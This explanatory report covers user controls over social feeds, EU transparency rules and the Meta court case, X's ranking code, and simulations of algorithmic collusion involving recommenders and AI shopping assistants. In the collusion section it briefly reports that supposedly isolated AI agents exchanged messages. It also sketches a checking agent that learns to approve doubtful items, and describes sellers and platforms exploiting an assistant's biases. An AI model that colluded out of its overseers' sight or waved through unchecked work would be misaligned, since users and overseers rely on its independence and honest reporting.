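The panel makes some parts of the ranking clearer than others. Tech and Social Cohesion explain that a constructive post may be angry or express strong disagreement. MySky tries to separate conflict that helps people relate across a difference from conflict that only provokes more reaction. That judgment is difficult, and reasonable people will differ on it. The panel can show how much weight the judgment carries, but if a learned model makes it, the user still may not know why one angry post counted as constructive and another didn't.

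In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, Stray (2026) says the project aims to be controllable, transparent, informative and trustworthy. The number of users is evidence that people are willing to try the feed, but not that it achieves these aims, and people who seek out a configurable feed probably care more about settings than most. But MySky's code is open and other programs can connect to it, so outsiders can check such claims much more easily for MySky than for Facebook. With suitable data, they could rerun a ranking with one setting changed.

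More settings do not necessarily produce a better feed. Students using Ahn and colleagues' news site received worse recommendations when they could edit the keywords in their profiles. MySky's users can also alter the ranking process, and the effect of that may be harder to predict than the effect of changing a keyword.

### Feeling in control and being in control

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* includes a text, apparently by Mosseri, saying that people feel less agency as software gets better at predicting what they want. A tool could restore that feeling without giving users much power over the feed. The study by Wu and colleagues shows how strongly a set of controls can affect the feeling on its own.

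The researchers built a mock-up of a TikTok-like app with controls that no major platform offers in this form. One set of sliders changed how much the recommender would rely on each of five types of data, including searches, viewing behaviour and friends' activity. Another changed the share of random posts. Coloured icons on each post showed which type of data had contributed most. Users could save their settings as "modes" for work or relaxation.

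The researchers recruited nineteen people through personal referrals to take part in 75-minute video calls. Twelve were students and seven were professionals, mostly in technology, research or design. Their average age was 28. Before the session, they rated the recommenders they used in everyday life for transparency and control on a five-point scale. They then explored the mock-up with a researcher present and rated it on the same questions. The average rating for control was 2.77 for the everyday recommenders and 4.51 for the mock-up.

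The increase is large, but no recommender was running behind the mock-up, so the second rating measures how much control people expected such a design to give them. They were also comparing a first look at a new design with years of using real apps, including times when those apps ignored their requests. The study had no group that tried a different mock-up, and participants may have been generous because they were talking to the people who designed the one they saw. Wu and colleagues tried to limit that generosity by asking about frustrations and confusion, and they intended the mock-up mainly to provoke discussion.

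Interview participants felt empowered when their actions produced immediate and noticeable changes. One said that understanding how an algorithm works had not made him feel in control of it. This suggests that users will feel in control if Facebook keeps its promise to respond within the session, though a quick response may not last.

Suppose celebrity gossip normally makes up 10 per cent of the posts in a user's feed, and she asks for less. Her next 50 posts contain none instead of the expected five, so the request appears to have worked completely. If the gossip then returns to its old level, she will see 95 gossip posts in the next 950. Over all 1,000 posts, the request has prevented five of the 100 gossip posts she would otherwise have seen, or 5 per cent.

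The snowboarding trial has a similar weakness. The reporter was surprised at how quickly the feed seemed to adjust, but a single clip of the wrong sport is too little evidence that it did. Digital Trends' *Facebook wants users to train its algorithm instead of fighting it* says "the real test" is whether the algorithm responds as well as Meta claims. No independent test of Meta's tools was known by mid-November 2026, so the evidence for them is mainly the company's statements and a few reporters' impressions.

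Some commentators doubt that the tools will change much. Social Media Today argues that few people use manual controls, and that Meta would be unlikely to offer this one if it expected users to change their feeds on a large scale. The second point is speculation about Meta's motives. The company may also gain from a tool that works, since people who see more of what they want may stay longer.

Trattner suggests testing whether an excluded topic returns before the exclusion expires, and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. Researchers could run both tests by copying an account, as Kaplan and colleagues did on TikTok. With four copies, they could also test how the system responds when a user's instructions conflict with their behaviour. They would ask for fewer disaster videos on two of the copies, then keep watching such videos on one of those two and on one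 of the others. The shares in the table are invented.

| | Stops watching disaster videos | Keeps watching them |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no request | 10% of the feed | 20% of the feed |
| Asks for fewer | 3% of the feed | 14% of the feed |

With these figures, the request removes 70 per cent of the disaster videos for a user who stops watching them, but only 30 per cent for one who keeps watching. The user who keeps watching might well conclude from her 14 per cent that Facebook had ignored her request. Repeating the measurement each week would show whether the request's effect also fades with time.

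## Laws on explaining feeds, and X's published code

Meta offers its topic lists and request boxes voluntarily and can withdraw them. The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give users some explanation and some control. X, formerly Twitter, has gone further than the DSA requires in one respect by publishing much of the code that ranks its posts.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

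Article 27 (text in Prighter's *Article 27*) requires online platforms that use recommenders to set out the main parameters in plain language in their terms and conditions, along with any options users have for changing them. A platform must explain why its recommender suggests certain content, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If it offers several ways of ranking, it must let users switch between them at any time through a control that is "directly and easily accessible" where the ranked content appears. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, used this rule in a complaint about YouTube.

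Unlike Article 27, Article 38 requires platforms to offer options, but only very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommenders, as Prighter's *Article 38* shows. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data, for example to predict their interests. A feed without profiling can be chronological, or it can be a list of the day's most-watched videos that is the same for everyone.

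Under the text of Article 17 published by the Council of the EU, a platform must give a user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons if it removes or demotes their post, or suspends their account, because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The article does not require a statement for viewers, or for someone whose post ranks low only because a model predicts that few people will like it, although this may look the same as a demotion to the person who posted it. The article also exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, so spammers are not entitled to reasons. Gmail similarly keeps its filter's workings from spammers.

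### What a list of parameters tells a user about one post

Suppose a platform states in its terms, "We rank posts by how likely you are to like, repost, reply to, hide or report them, and by how likely the author is to respond to you. Conversations count for more than likes." A user named Lotte opens the app and sees a stranger's complaint about bus fares above her cousin's holiday photo.

The terms suggest that the platform predicted she would join a conversation about bus fares. She can't tell from them which prediction put the complaint first, how high that prediction was, what she had done to cause it, or whether the platform predicted she would agree or argue.

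The list still has some use. If Lotte knows that replies count heavily, she can stop answering posts that annoy her. A regulator can compare the stated parameters with how the system behaves. But the platform only has to put the list in its terms and conditions, which few people read, so most users will not learn from it.

### Whether the choice of a feed must last

Facebook and Instagram already had a feed without profiling when Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in 2025. Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that Meta hid this feed behind a logo and that users who chose it lost direct access to their messages. The apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever users reopened them.

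The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025, less than four weeks before the Dutch parliamentary elections. *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025) explains that the court found Meta in breach of Article 27 because the alternative feed was not directly and easily accessible in several parts of the apps. The court also found that resetting the user's choice breached Article 25, which prohibits "dark patterns", interface designs that undermine free choice.

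*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that users have to act deliberately to choose a feed without profiling, so merely moving to another section of the app cannot count as a decision to undo that choice. The court also reasoned that making users choose again every time leads to "choice fatigue".

The court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice when she changes sections or reopens the app, and to make the option easier to find. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

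Meta had argued that any measures should end after the elections and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri takes this as a sign that Meta did not intend to comply at all. That reading is harsh, since lawyers often make alternative arguments, but if the court had accepted both arguments, the measures would have ended before any user saw a change. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

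On 10 March the appeal judges upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment, *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd. versus Stichting Bits of Freedom* (2026), is of limited use for interpreting the DSA. Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the law, so the judges dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. Both rulings are also provisional, and Meta plans to contest the breach in full proceedings.

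Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta now seemed to comply with all the orders, though the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so in time. About 4 per cent of users did not get the changes until mid-March or later.

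Bits of Freedom found compliance hard to check because Meta introduced the changes in stages and often showed different groups of users different versions of a screen. A tester who saw the old design could not tell whether it was a breach, a bug or an experiment.

The orders protect only users in the Netherlands. In a parliamentary answer published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government said that the ruling did not set a stricter national standard and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the DSA means. When Fabbri wrote in July 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, had not officially interpreted the rule on switching feeds. That month the Commission published preliminary findings that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations. Those findings are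 about the harm a feed may do and don't settle how long a user's choice of feed must last.

### How many people would switch

A draft Australian law announced on 8 September 2026 would require platforms to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice between personalised recommendations and posts from accounts they follow, according to NPR's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026). The maximum penalty would be A$109.2 million. The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* reports that the draft still had to go through consultation.

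A notice reaches people who would never look through the settings, but its effect depends heavily on what happens when they dismiss it. Suppose that, of 1,000 people who receive one, 150 choose a feed of accounts they follow, 250 choose recommendations, and 600 close the notice without choosing. If those 600 keep the recommendations, 15 per cent of users end up with the feed of followed accounts, compared with 75 per cent if the platform switches them to it. Most experts who spoke to the Straits Times would have preferred recommendations to stay off until users turn them on, though they expected platforms to react more fiercely to that.

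Little public evidence exists on how many people choose a feed without profiling. As late as August 2025, the Commission was advertising a contract for researchers to study how often users switch, Fabbri reports. Rashina Hoda, a software engineering professor at Monash University, told the Straits Times that inertia might keep many Australians from opting out. Some users may also not know about the option, a problem Liu and colleagues found with YouTube's "Not interested" button.

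Usage figures from before the Dutch ruling would be misleading. Suppose Lotte prefers the chronological feed and opens Instagram 12 times a day, but bothers to switch only three times. Meta would record her using the profiled feed in 75 per cent of her sessions. Now that Meta has to preserve the choice in the Netherlands, it could measure what people want much better by counting how many still have the chronological feed months after selecting it.

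A low number would not prove the option useless, because some people have good reasons to keep their recommendations. In Harvard Gazette's *Lately, my algorithm is trash*, the law professor Cass Sunstein says he likes personalisation, which spares him posts about hockey and Jell-O. He wants protection from manipulation, not from personalisation. A 17-year-old in the same article was tired of a feed full of school proms. Switching to a feed of accounts she follows might not have helped, since her friends were probably posting about proms too.

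### Calculating a score from the 2023 code

The DSA's rules on parameters are meant to inform users. When a platform publishes its code, people who can read it may explain it to others. Twitter released much of its ranking code in March 2023, and soon afterwards its documentation listed the weights the ranker gave to ten possible actions.

For each post, a neural network predicted how likely the user was to take each action. The ranker multiplied each probability by the action's weight and added the results. The table applies six of the ten published weights to Lotte's two posts, using invented probabilities.

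| Action | Weight | Chance for bus fares | Points | Chance for photo | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.15 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 4% | 0.54 | 2% | 0.27 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.4% | 0.30 |
| Negative reaction, such as muting the author | −74 | 0.4% | −0.30 | 0.1% | −0.07 |
| Report | −369 | 0.05% | −0.18 | 0% | 0 |
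| Score | | | 0.83 | | 0.66 |

The complaint about bus fares ranks first, although Lotte is 15 times as likely to like the photo. Without the points for a reply that the author engages with, the photo would lead by 0.36 to 0.08. "You may get into a conversation with the author" would therefore be a faithful explanation, and much more useful to Lotte than the list of parameters.

The ranker applied the weights to predictions about one viewer, not to the totals under a post. So although a reply has 27 times the weight of a like, a post with one reply does not necessarily score the same as a post with 27 likes. Rare actions need large weights to have any effect, which is part of the reason the weight for reports is so large.

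The calculation also depends on predictions that outsiders cannot reproduce, because Twitter published the design of the network that made them but not the trained network or the user data that went into it. If the predicted chance that Lotte reports the complaint were 0.10 per cent instead of 0.05, the complaint would score just below the photo. Other parts of the system then adjusted the scores, for example to avoid showing too many posts by one author in a row.

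### Less to read in 2026

In January 2026 X published the code of a rebuilt recommender. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the Grok model made by X's sister company xAI. The network predicts how likely a user is to take each of various actions, based on her recent likes, replies and other engagement. The ranker still combines these predictions in a weighted sum. But X said it had removed every hand-designed feature and most hand-written rules, and the January release did not include the values of the weights or the trained network that ranked posts on the live service. Without those values, nobody could repeat the calculation for Lotte's posts with the new weights, even using invented probabilities.

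The more a system relies on a learned model, the less a reader can learn from its code. Suppose a platform ranks local news lower than other posts. If an engineer wrote a rule that halves the score of local news, a reader can find that line and object to it. But if the network has learned from past behaviour that people seldom reply to local news, the effect may be just as large, and no line of code shows it. The law firm Freshfields' *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA* similarly says that technical documentation is often difficult to understand in isolation when a system uses machine learning.

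Removing the rules makes it easier for outside readers to confirm that the published code contains no deliberate favours, because shorter code with few exceptions leaves fewer places to hide one. But readers still have to take X's word that this is the code it runs.

### Who gains from disclosure

Public code can reveal things a company would not have thought to explain. Soon after the 2023 release, readers found labels recording whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, Twitter's owner. Twitter said it used the labels only for statistics, and it deleted them. Readers could not tell from the code alone whether that explanation was complete.

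The main argument against publishing weights is that people will exploit them. Users who know that a reply has a weight of 75 if the post's author engages with it have a reason to answer every comment and to write posts that provoke comments. Some of this produces real conversation, but it also rewards people who start quarrels. Published weights also go out of date when the company changes them, so honest readers may draw wrong conclusions while professional manipulators keep testing the live system.

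Giving researchers access avoids some of this problem. Verfassungsblog (2023) argues that it would add scrutiny beyond platforms' own risk assessments and audits, and help show which countermeasures work. Platforms have often obstructed such research, and *Regulating high-reach AI* notes that strict terms of service hampered independent studies. In a Dutch lawsuit, the foundation Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie alleges that X still gives researchers too little access.

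Researchers who could run the trained network would learn more than from its code alone. They could apply removal tests, for example by deleting a user's reply to a post about bus fares. Spammers would learn little from this if the network stayed on X's computers and the researchers published only overall results. Lotte would still not know why she saw a particular post unless X told her.

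## A simulated market where ranker and sellers learn separately

Researchers with full access to X's ranking network could learn how it treats posts but still miss harm that arises when several programs act on the same person. For example, an online shop's ranker orders the products a shopper sees, sellers tune the descriptions to increase sales, and the shopper may let an AI assistant pick a product. Each program can learn separately, from its own results.

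### Four things called coordination

Suppose two shops both charge a high price for the same headphones. Their pricing programs could have arrived at those prices in four different ways, all of which people call coordination.

The programs may exchange messages, for example about tomorrow's prices. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages that July, though these agents were not recommenders.

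The pricing programs may instead learn to respond to each other. If each program has learned that the other shop soon responds to its price cuts with a cut of its own, both may keep their prices high without exchanging messages. *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) counts this as tacit collusion.

The programs may also depend on one shared component. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) notes that many American landlords use pricing software from one company, RealPage, to help set rents. Two landlords who have never met can raise rents together because both get recommendations from the same program, much as several spam filters can hide the same message because they use the same blocklist.

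Finally, the programs may have aligned incentives without interacting. If buyers take a high price as a sign of good sound, each shop does best by charging a lot, whatever the other shop does.

A remedy for one of these may do nothing about another. Blocking messages would not stop the programs from tracking each other's prices. Hiding prices would not help if both shops rent the same software, or if buyers are easy to mislead.

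### Pricing programs that punish price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs were not instructed to collude and could not send each other messages. In each round, each program chose one of 15 prices, with both prices from the previous round as input.

The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. In this market a situation was a pair of previous prices and an action was one of 15 prices, so the table had 225 rows and 15 columns. Each entry estimated how much profit a price would bring in that situation, including profit in later rounds. Each program picked prices at random at first, then increasingly often chose the price with the highest entry.

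After each round, the program updates the entry for the price it has just tried. With the settings that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the rule was:

new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best entry in the next situation)

The factor 0.95 makes later profit count for slightly less than profit now.

Suppose that two programs both charge a high price and each earns 10 per round. If this continues forever, it is worth 10 / (1 − 0.95), or 200, to each program. A program that cuts its price earns 15 in that round. If the rival did not react, the cut would be worth 15 + 0.95 × 200, or 205, which is more than 200. If the rival also cuts its price and the situation after that is worth only 190, the cut is worth 15 + 0.95 × 190, or 195.5. A program whose entry for cutting is 205 will lower it to 203.6 after the rival reacts this way once. After five such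 reactions the entry is below 200, so keeping the price high has the higher value.

The simulated programs learned to behave in much this way. On a scale where 0 is the profit under ordinary competition and 100 is the profit of a monopoly, their profits ended up between 70 and 90. Programs that had failed to learn might also charge too much and earn high profits, so Calvano and colleagues tested for collusion by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its price too, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the first program lost more from the forced cut than it gained.

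When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could punish a price cut, profits were only slightly above the competitive level. This is good evidence that the programs kept prices high by responding to each other.

It is weaker evidence about real shops. With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years if they changed prices once an hour, though they started raising prices much earlier. Collusion was also harder with more sellers, and the score fell from 85 with two sellers to 64 with three and 56 with four. Wang, Huang and colleagues report in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* that collusion between programs that learn only by trial and error typically fails in larger markets, although simple pricing rules can raise prices with up to five sellers.

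Dorner also doubts that self-learning programs can do this in markets more complex than the simulations, and thinks it is probably too early to change the law because of them. He is more worried about shared pricing software, which he suggests may already call for legislation.

### A platform, six sellers and an automated shopper

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) applies Q-learning to a market in which the learners do different jobs. An online platform ranks six products. Each product's seller writes the description and can bid for a higher ranking. An AI shopping assistant then chooses one product for the consumer. Affonso argues that the platform and the sellers learn separately to exploit the assistant's weaknesses, and that consumers lose more than the two effects would suggest on their own.

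Prices in this market are fixed, so nobody can collude to raise them. Consumers lose only when the assistant picks a worse product. Affonso measures consumer surplus as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, both on the same scale.

The platform chooses how much bids count in the ranking and which product gets a badge such as "Top Pick". It also chooses whether to add a decoy, an unattractive offer that makes another product look better. Each seller chooses one of three bids and one of four levels of persuasion in its description, from plain to very aggressive.

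The assistant is not a running language model. It is a formula that gives each product a score, U:

U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses

The bonuses represent its biases. A product gets 0.90 for being in the top three, another 0.40 for being first, 0.15 for being last and 1.20 for the badge, and loses 0.35 if it carries a "Sponsored" label. The most persuasive description adds 1.50 in first place but only about 0.77 in the middle of the list.

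The assistant does not always pick the highest score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into chances:

chance of choosing a product = e^U for that product / sum of e^U for all six products

Here e is the constant 2.718. The best product, A, has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, which together contribute 0.135 − 0.147 = −0.012 to U. If A is first and has the badge, its bonuses are 0.90 + 0.40 + 1.20 = 2.50, so U is 2.488 and e^U is 12.04. For the other five products, e^U adds up to 7.78. The assistant therefore chooses A with a probability of 12.04 / (12.04 + 7.78), or 61 per cent.

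The table compares this with a ranking by bids alone. In that ranking, the worst product, F, has bought first place and the badge, and the others follow in order of quality. All six descriptions are plain.

| Product | Quality | Price | Bonuses, ranked by quality | Chance | Bonuses, F bids for first place | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.490 | 2.50 | 61% | 0.90 | 15% |
| B | 0.75 | 0.445 | 0.90 | 12% | 0.90 | 15% |
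| C | 0.60 | 0.410 | 0.90 | 12% | 0 | 6% |
| D | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0 | 5% | 0 | 6% |
| E | 0.30 | 0.340 | 0 | 5% | 0.15 | 7% |
| F | 0.20 | 0.320 | 0.15 | 5% | 2.15 | 51% |

The average surplus falls from 0.30 to 0.06. If F's seller also writes the most persuasive description, F's chance rises from 51 to 82 per cent, and the average surplus drops below zero. The same description would have raised F's chance only from 5 to 14 per cent if F had stayed in last place. Affonso's core argument is that the platform decides which product gets the assistant's attention, and the seller's text then has more effect.

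### What happened when the programs learned

Affonso ran the market 100 times, for 20,000 rounds each, and averaged the results over the last 8,000 rounds. In the baseline, the platform ranked by quality and the sellers neither bid nor embellished.

| Who learned | Consumer surplus | Change | Platform's revenue | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (baseline) | 0.303 | | 0.000 | 0.326 |
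| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% | 0.000 | 0.315 |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% | 0.003 | 0.324 |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% | 0.027 | 0.256 |

Adding the two separate effects would give a loss of 27.0 − 9.6, or 17.4 per cent. The actual loss when both sides learned was 37.1 per cent. Affonso attributes the difference of 19.7 percentage points to the platform's and sellers' strategies reinforcing each other.

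Affonso explains the gain when only the sellers learned by arguing that better sellers have higher margins and can afford to put more work into their descriptions, so persuasive text becomes a sign of quality. However, the model's payoffs subtract nothing for persuasion. A simpler explanation is that persuasive text works best in first place, where a ranking by quality puts the best product. If all six sellers write the most persuasive description, the assistant's formula gives a surplus of 0.337, close to the simulated 0.333.

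The 27.0 per cent loss is harder to attribute to learning. The platform earns a share of the winning seller's bid. When only the platform learned, the sellers never bid, so it earned nothing under any ranking rule and had no reward to learn from. It may have settled on rules at random. The baseline is unusually good for consumers, and many random changes would make it worse. By the formula, removing product A's badge while still ranking by quality lowers the surplus from 0.304 to 0.226.

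Another of Affonso's tests supports the same conclusion. All the sellers made the same fixed bid, so the platform earned the same amount whichever product won. Consumer surplus still fell by 37.4 per cent. Affonso concludes that the harm doesn't depend on clever sellers. It also can't have depended on the platform finding a profitable way to exploit the assistant, because every ranking rule was equally profitable.

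When both sides learned, sellers did bid and the platform did have something to gain, so learning may have contributed to the harm, but the published comparisons can't show how much. A useful test would let the sellers learn while the platform changed its rules at random. If consumers still lost about 37 per cent, the platform's learning would not explain the loss.

### When the ranking ignores quality

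In a further test, Affonso fixed the weight of bids in the ranking and let only the sellers learn. A weight of 0 means the platform ranks by quality alone, and a weight of 1 means it ranks by bids alone.

| Bid weight | Effect of the sellers' learning on consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% gain |
| 0.33 | 8.2% gain |
| 0.50 | 7.1% gain |
| 0.67 | 7.6% gain |
| 1 | 69.2% loss |

The sellers harmed consumers only when the ranking gave no weight to quality. Affonso takes this as evidence that the platform is a gatekeeper that decides whether the sellers' persuasion helps or hurts. If the result held in real markets, it would be encouraging, because a platform could sell prominence without harming consumers as long as its ranking gave quality some weight.

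The sharp jump may be partly due to how the program orders tied products. With a weight of 0.67, one step up in a seller's bid counts for more than the whole difference in quality between A and F, so quality decides the order only among sellers with equal bids. With a weight of 1, the published formula doesn't rank sellers with equal bids, so their order depends on a detail of the program. If that detail puts poor products first, it could produce much of the 69.2 per cent loss by itself. Affonso has published the code, so others can check this.

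The test also seems to conflict with the main result. When both sides learned, the average bid weight was between 0.66 and 0.73, close to a level at which sellers did no harm. One possible explanation is that the platform switched between rules. It could have ranked by bids alone in 58 per cent of rounds, where consumers lost 69 per cent, and given quality some weight in the rest, where they gained 8 per cent. The average loss would then be about 37 per cent, and the average bid weight could still be about 0.7. When only one extreme setting is harmful, the share of rounds at that setting is more informative than the average weight.

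### How realistic the shopper is

Affonso bases the formula's strong bias towards the top of the list on a test of AI shopping agents, in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of a list 77 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed similar patterns. All three models date from 2025, and their successors may have different biases.

Some other parts of the formula come from research on people. The bonus for a badge draws on a field experiment in which endorsed services received 40.6 per cent more orders. In the formula, the badge more than triples a product's odds of being chosen, so this bonus isn't conservative, although Affonso describes the bonuses that way.

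Quality and price also have little effect on the assistant's choice. Together they make A's score only 0.054 higher than F's, while first place adds 1.30. If we remove all the biases, the formula chooses A 17 per cent of the time and F 16 per cent, which is almost random. The average surplus is then about 0.140, lower than the 0.191 that consumers received after both sides had learned to exploit the biased assistant.

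In this model, consumers do well in the baseline because the platform ranks honestly and the assistant follows the ranking. Affonso suggests that removing the assistant's position bias would eliminate nearly 80 per cent of the harm. Removing the bias would make the assistant harder to exploit, but would also stop it from benefiting from a good ranking. Consumers would gain only if the assistant also paid more attention to quality.

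The same weakness affects a test that Affonso presents as a safeguard against false results. With an unbiased assistant, learning by the platform and the sellers changed consumer surplus by only about half a per cent. Affonso concludes that the biases cause the harm. That is true in this model, but the unbiased assistant chooses almost at random, so the platform and the sellers can do little to influence its choices. An unbiased assistant that chose well would have been a more useful comparison.

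Affonso ran 82 variations, with different numbers of sellers, learning methods and strengths of bias. Consumers still lost 15.1 per cent when they ignored half of the assistant's choices and bought the best product instead. The loss is therefore unlikely to depend on one particular setting. But every variation uses some version of the same formula, so the results don't show what a running language model would do. To find out, researchers would have to have a real assistant choose from real product pages and let a ranker and several sellers adapt to its choices.

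### Whether "collusion" is the right word

Calvano and colleagues reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing firms that deviate. Dorner adds that the punishment should be costly to the firm that imposes it. A shop that matches a rival's price cut because that is its most profitable response is just competing.

In Affonso's market, sellers don't punish each other for honest descriptions, and the platform doesn't punish anyone for low bids. Affonso accepts this and argues that punishment is unnecessary because the platform and the sellers each benefit from exploiting the assistant, whatever the others do.

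But the sellers' total profit fell by 21.5 per cent when both sides learned, because they bid against each other. The platform gained 0.027, while consumers lost 0.112 and sellers 0.070. This resembles an advertising race more than a cartel, whose members expect to earn more together than they would by competing. These sellers would have had good reason to refuse such an agreement. The worst seller did gain, as its share of sales rose from 5.5 to 18.6 per cent, but the best seller lost 41 per cent of its profit.

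Affonso also says that no one in the market takes account of what the others do. This is not quite true of the main simulation, where each learner's table has separate rows for different levels of recent bidding and persuasion, so its choices can depend on the others' behaviour. But consumers also lost 28 to 31 per cent with three simpler learning methods that keep no record of the situation and track only how well each action has done. The harm therefore hardly depended on memory, which was essential to the high prices in Calvano and colleagues' market. That supports Affonso's view that this is a different phenomenon.

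"Aligned incentives" would be a better name than "collusion" when everyone gains from misleading the same shopper, though even that overstates how well the sellers' interests matched the platform's. The name matters because it affects what regulators look for. According to Dorner, American courts usually require evidence of an agreement, and in this market there would be none. Affonso makes the same point and proposes other measures that make sense whether or not the problem is called collusion, such as minimum standards for how well shopping assistants resist manipulation, and liability for platforms whose design makes manipulation easy.

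### How a recommender can raise or lower prices

A recommender can also affect collusion between sellers without taking part in it. Xu, Lee and Tan (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, added a recommender to the type of market Calvano and colleagues had studied, in which Q-learning programs set the prices. They fitted their model of how consumers search and buy to real data, then compared three recommenders: one that maximised the platform's revenue, one that maximised the benefit to consumers, and one that chose products at random.

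Prices rose when the recommender maximised revenue and fell when it maximised the benefit to consumers. When Xu and colleagues mixed the two goals, prices changed steadily with the weight on each.

A small example shows why the goal matters. Two sellers offer equally good headphones at a price of 10, and the platform shows each of 100 visitors one of the two. Of the visitors who see a pair at 10, 40 per cent buy it, and 48 per cent would buy it at 8. Each seller starts with 50 visitors and takes in 200. One seller considers cutting its price to 8.

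| The recommender maximises | Which pair it shows after the cut | What the seller that cut its price takes in |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | The pair at 10, since 100 visitors bring in 400 instead of 384 | 0 |
| Benefit to consumers | The pair at 8 | 384 |

The revenue-maximising recommender penalises a seller for cutting its price, so neither pricing program has to retaliate. It can do this without information about the programs' strategies. The other recommender rewards price cuts enough that the programs will probably learn to undercut each other.

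Xu and colleagues also found that showing more products sometimes left consumers worse off, even when the recommender worked for their benefit. A longer list makes it easier to find something suitable, but harder for the platform to reward low prices. If visitors see both pairs of headphones, some will buy the more expensive pair because they prefer its colour, so its seller has less reason to cut the price. The problem grew as products became more different. When products were much alike, buyers mostly took the cheapest, and a longer list helped.

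This is still a simulation with simple pricing programs, although its consumers are more realistic than Affonso's assistant. The main lesson for regulators is that examining the pricing software may not be enough. Two marketplaces could use identical pricing programs but end up with different prices because their recommenders are designed for different goals. A buyer could not see this from the list of products. Even from a faithful explanation, such as "We show the products that earn us most", she would not learn that the rule had also raised the prices.

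### Recommenders made of several agents

Some newer recommenders are designed as several programs that exchange messages. *The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) describes one that helps a user plan a child's birthday party. Separate agents look for cakes, decorations and presents. Another agent checks that everything fits the theme and is gluten-free where necessary, and another ranks the results.

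The paper lists "emergent misalignment and collusion" as one of five groups of problems that such systems face. The concern is reasonable, because an agent that checks the others' work protects the user only if it stays independent of them. Suppose the operator trains all the agents to increase the number of parties users book. The checking agent may learn to approve a doubtful cake, since rejecting it delays the booking. This could happen without any agent proposing it to another, and the user would see only the list of suggestions.

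However, this paper is about definitions and open problems, and it does not demonstrate collusion. Its experiment compares how well single programs and groups of agents rank products. Groups were not better in general and helped mainly with users whose past purchases were very varied, which gives operators a reason to avoid unnecessary agents.

### Evidence from systems in use

None of this research shows that a deployed spam filter or recommender has coordinated covertly with another system. The studies by Calvano, Affonso, Xu and their colleagues took place in simulated markets. The closest evidence from real markets concerns pricing software. Xu and colleagues cite research in which firms' prices were higher and moved together more after the firms adopted pricing algorithms, but they call this evidence suggestive. Higher prices could result from learned responses, shared software, or more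 accurate estimates of what customers will pay.

The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that covert coordination is rare. Calvano and colleagues point out that collusion is hard to detect from market outcomes and that firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works. The same is true of most rankers and filters, and an outsider would usually need data from more than one company to detect coordination.

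## Detecting bias and coordination from the outside

A user who suspects a recommender of favouring certain items can usually see only her own recommendations, but several users can learn more by comparing theirs. *Detecting Sponsored Recommendations* (Krishnasamy, Sen and colleagues, 2015) describes how a small group could detect hidden advertising without any data from the company. Coordination between companies' programs is harder to detect, because programs that learn independently can arrive at the same prices as programs that collude.

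### Advertisements disguised as recommendations

Suppose a film site takes money to promote eight films and mixes them, unlabelled, with its ordinary recommendations. Anna is shown one of the eight and dislikes it. A recommender with no paid promotions would also suggest some films she dislikes, because its estimate of her taste is imperfect and because it sometimes suggests a film at random to gather data on her taste. She therefore can't tell from one bad suggestion whether the film was a paid promotion.

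An unbiased recommender's mistakes depend on each user's taste, so across users they should be spread over many films. Paid promotion sends the same few films to everyone, so Krishnasamy and colleagues test whether dislikes concentrate on a few items.

Each member of the group receives one recommendation per round and reports only whether it was satisfactory. For every item, the test counts the members who have received it so far and disliked it. After t rounds, it adds up the t largest counts:

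S(t) = largest count + second largest + … + t-th largest

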